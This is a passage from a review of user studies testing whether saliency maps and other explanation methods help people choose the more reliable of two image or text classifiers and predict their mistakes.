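Researchers can ask people which of two networks looks more reliable instead of fixing a reference in advance. Selvaraju and colleagues did this with AlexNet and VGG-16, which had mean average precisions of 69.2% and 79.1% on Pascal VOC 2007. They used only images that both networks had classified correctly, so the networks' classifications gave no hint about which was better. Fifty-four online workers saw a map from each network, in random order, and rated the networks' relative reliability on a scale from −2 to 2.

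Viewers favoured VGG-16 by an average rating of 1.27 when shown Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 when shown guided backpropagation, where 1 meant "slightly more reliable". They preferred the more accurate network without seeing any difference between the two networks' answers.

The basis for their ratings is less clear. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM are the two methods whose maps barely changed in the main randomisation test. In another experiment with the same two networks, 43 workers saw maps for images that contained two kinds of object and had to say which object each map was for. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation, where guessing would give 50%. So people couldn't identify the object from guided backpropagation maps, yet other viewers still used such maps to rate VGG-16 a full point higher.

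The viewers may have preferred maps that showed the object more sharply or completely. Smaller filters in the first layer could make VGG-16's maps sharper, as they could for the two jet networks. Testing a pair in which the less accurate network has the sharper maps would show whether viewers still trust the more accurate one.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) set a harder task in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, the paper that introduced LIME. Their two classifiers worked on text instead of images and had to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. One reached 94% accuracy on the test set, partly by using words from the message headers that had nothing to do with religion. The other, trained on cleaned messages, reached 89%. On a separate collection of religious texts, the second did better, with 69% to the first's 57%. People who saw the words that LIME marked as important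 chose the second classifier up to 89% of the time.

This is closer to the real problem, because test accuracy alone would have led to the wrong choice. But Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that the experiment had no test of statistical significance and no group without explanations, so it's unknown how many people would have chosen correctly from the messages and answers alone. A highlighted word such as "Posting" is also easier to interpret than a highlighted image patch, because the word is itself the cue, while the patch could stand for a colour, a texture or a shape.

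*Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) reports a similar experiment that included images. Its method, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), starts with small patches, repeatedly merges neighbouring ones that together contribute more to the class score, and displays the score at each stage. For a picture of an ice hockey puck, ACD showed that a VGG-16 network separated "puck" from the other leading classes only after the patches for the puck and a player's skates had merged.

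Eleven graduate students had to identify the more accurate of two networks. Each question showed two images, one that only the first network classified correctly and one that only the second did, so counting right answers didn't help. On ImageNet, the students did better than chance with only one of the four methods, ACD. Its lead over the other three was not statistically significant, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.15. Each student answered three questions per method, which gave only 33 answers for each.

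The weaker network was a copy of the better one with 0.8% of its weights shuffled, which lowered accuracy from 42.8% to 32.3%. Even the better network was far less accurate than VGG16 in Wang and colleagues' competition, which reached 73.4%. Shuffling weights damages a network at random, which may just make its maps look untidy. The students never had to recognise a network that had learned a plausible but wrong rule.

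Singh and colleagues also asked the students to rank the four methods by how much each helped them trust a prediction. On ImageNet, ACD had an average rank of 3.5 out of 4, and this time its lead was significant. The evidence that ACD increases trust is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps people tell which network to trust.

### Predicting what a network will do

People who understand a network should be able to predict its answers, including its mistakes. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested this with 64 people with a technical background and a VGG16 network trained on Pascal VOC 2012. For each of 14 new pictures, the participants predicted whether the network would detect a given object, either a cat or a horse. To prepare, they saw 12 similar pictures with the network's results: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw LRP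 maps for these examples.

With the maps, 60.7% of the predictions were correct, compared with 55.1% without them. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct prediction per 14 pictures. The network was wrong on eight of the 14 pictures, so someone who always predicted a mistake would have been right 57.1% of the time, almost as often as the people with maps. Showing the network's class scores made no significant difference.

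Participants had the most trouble predicting the network's mistakes. Their predictions were correct 79.4% of the time when the network had detected the object, 46.9% when it had raised a false alarm and 36.7% when it had missed the object. They expected the network to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right on only 42.9% of the pictures. Maps of missed objects offered little help because they usually highlighted very little and could not show what evidence the network would have needed.

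The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. When participants had maps, 83.9% of the features they thought the network used were parts of the object or things near it, such as legs or a saddle. Without maps, the share was 54.6%, and participants mentioned colour and background more often. The shift towards parts and nearby things helps if the network depends on them, but if it depends on brightness or contrast, which have no single location, the maps may draw attention away from the cause.

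Shitole and colleagues had more success with diagrams of several sufficient sets of patches than with single saliency maps. Their students had to predict the network's confidence in partly hidden pictures. The diagrams showed how that confidence changed when patches disappeared, which is much closer to this task than what a saliency map shows.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (May 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues asked a narrower question, whether people can predict where a feature inside a network will respond. The study covers six vision transformers and 377 participants. For each feature, people saw an artificial image that activated it strongly, nine photographs that did the same, and heatmaps of where the feature responded in them. They then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new photograph. Others described features in words and rated their own confidence.

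The clicking scores ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images. Chance is 50, so people can learn to locate many features, at least in transformers. But DINOv2 had the highest average confidence, 3.68 out of 5, despite having the lowest score. A person who chose between networks by how well they felt they understood the features could therefore choose the one they understood least.

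Neither the match between a network's regions and the regions that people attend to (rank correlation 0.14) nor ImageNet accuracy (−0.48, not significant) predicted the clicking scores. With six networks, only very strong relations would be detectable, such as the correlation of 0.91 between the scores and how concentrated the features were. Concentrated features are easier for people to check, but that doesn't make them good evidence, since the copyright tag would probably score very well too.

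Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in an older test of the same ability, which included convolutional networks. In that test, people saw images that activated a feature strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. When the researchers replaced the strongly activating images with uninformative ones, people should have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32, because they could still rule out one of the images. ResNet-50 scored higher in the original test, at 83% against 80%, but the transformer's score was further above its baseline with uninformative images, by about 26 points against 23 for ResNet-50.

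### Which decisions the maps can support

The most convincing results come from cases where people spotted a cue that should not affect the answer. Examples include the tag, the message headers and the hairstyles in the doctor and nurse pictures. Another is the snow in a separate experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, where explanations lowered people's trust in a classifier that used the background to tell wolves from huskies. In each case, the cue occupied its own part of the image or text, and people knew without training that it was irrelevant. There is much less reason to expect success with a cue that lies on the object itself or has no location.

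The evidence from images supports using the regions to pick the generally better network, but it is of little practical use. The two networks differed in accuracy by about ten percentage points in both the AlexNet and VGG-16 experiment and the shuffled-weights experiment. A labelled test set would show a gap of that size more reliably and with less effort than maps. Maps are needed when the accuracies are close, as they were for horses, or when the test set contains the same shortcut as the training set. Neither image experiment covered such a case, and VAC-CNN's study of 12 students had no correct answers to check their conclusions against.

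The results on using regions to predict individual mistakes are mostly unfavourable, which matters to anyone who has to decide, picture by picture, which of two disagreeing networks to believe. In a study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, participants got little more from ordinary saliency maps than they could have got from a fixed rule.

A fairer test of whether maps help people decide which network to trust would use pairs of convolutional networks with equal test accuracy. In some pairs, one network would rely on a planted shortcut, either beside the object or on it. The other pairs would have no shortcut, to measure how often people suspect a sound network. One group of people would see the images and the networks' answers, and a second group would also see the maps. The score would be the share of people who choose the network that does better once the shortcut is removed.
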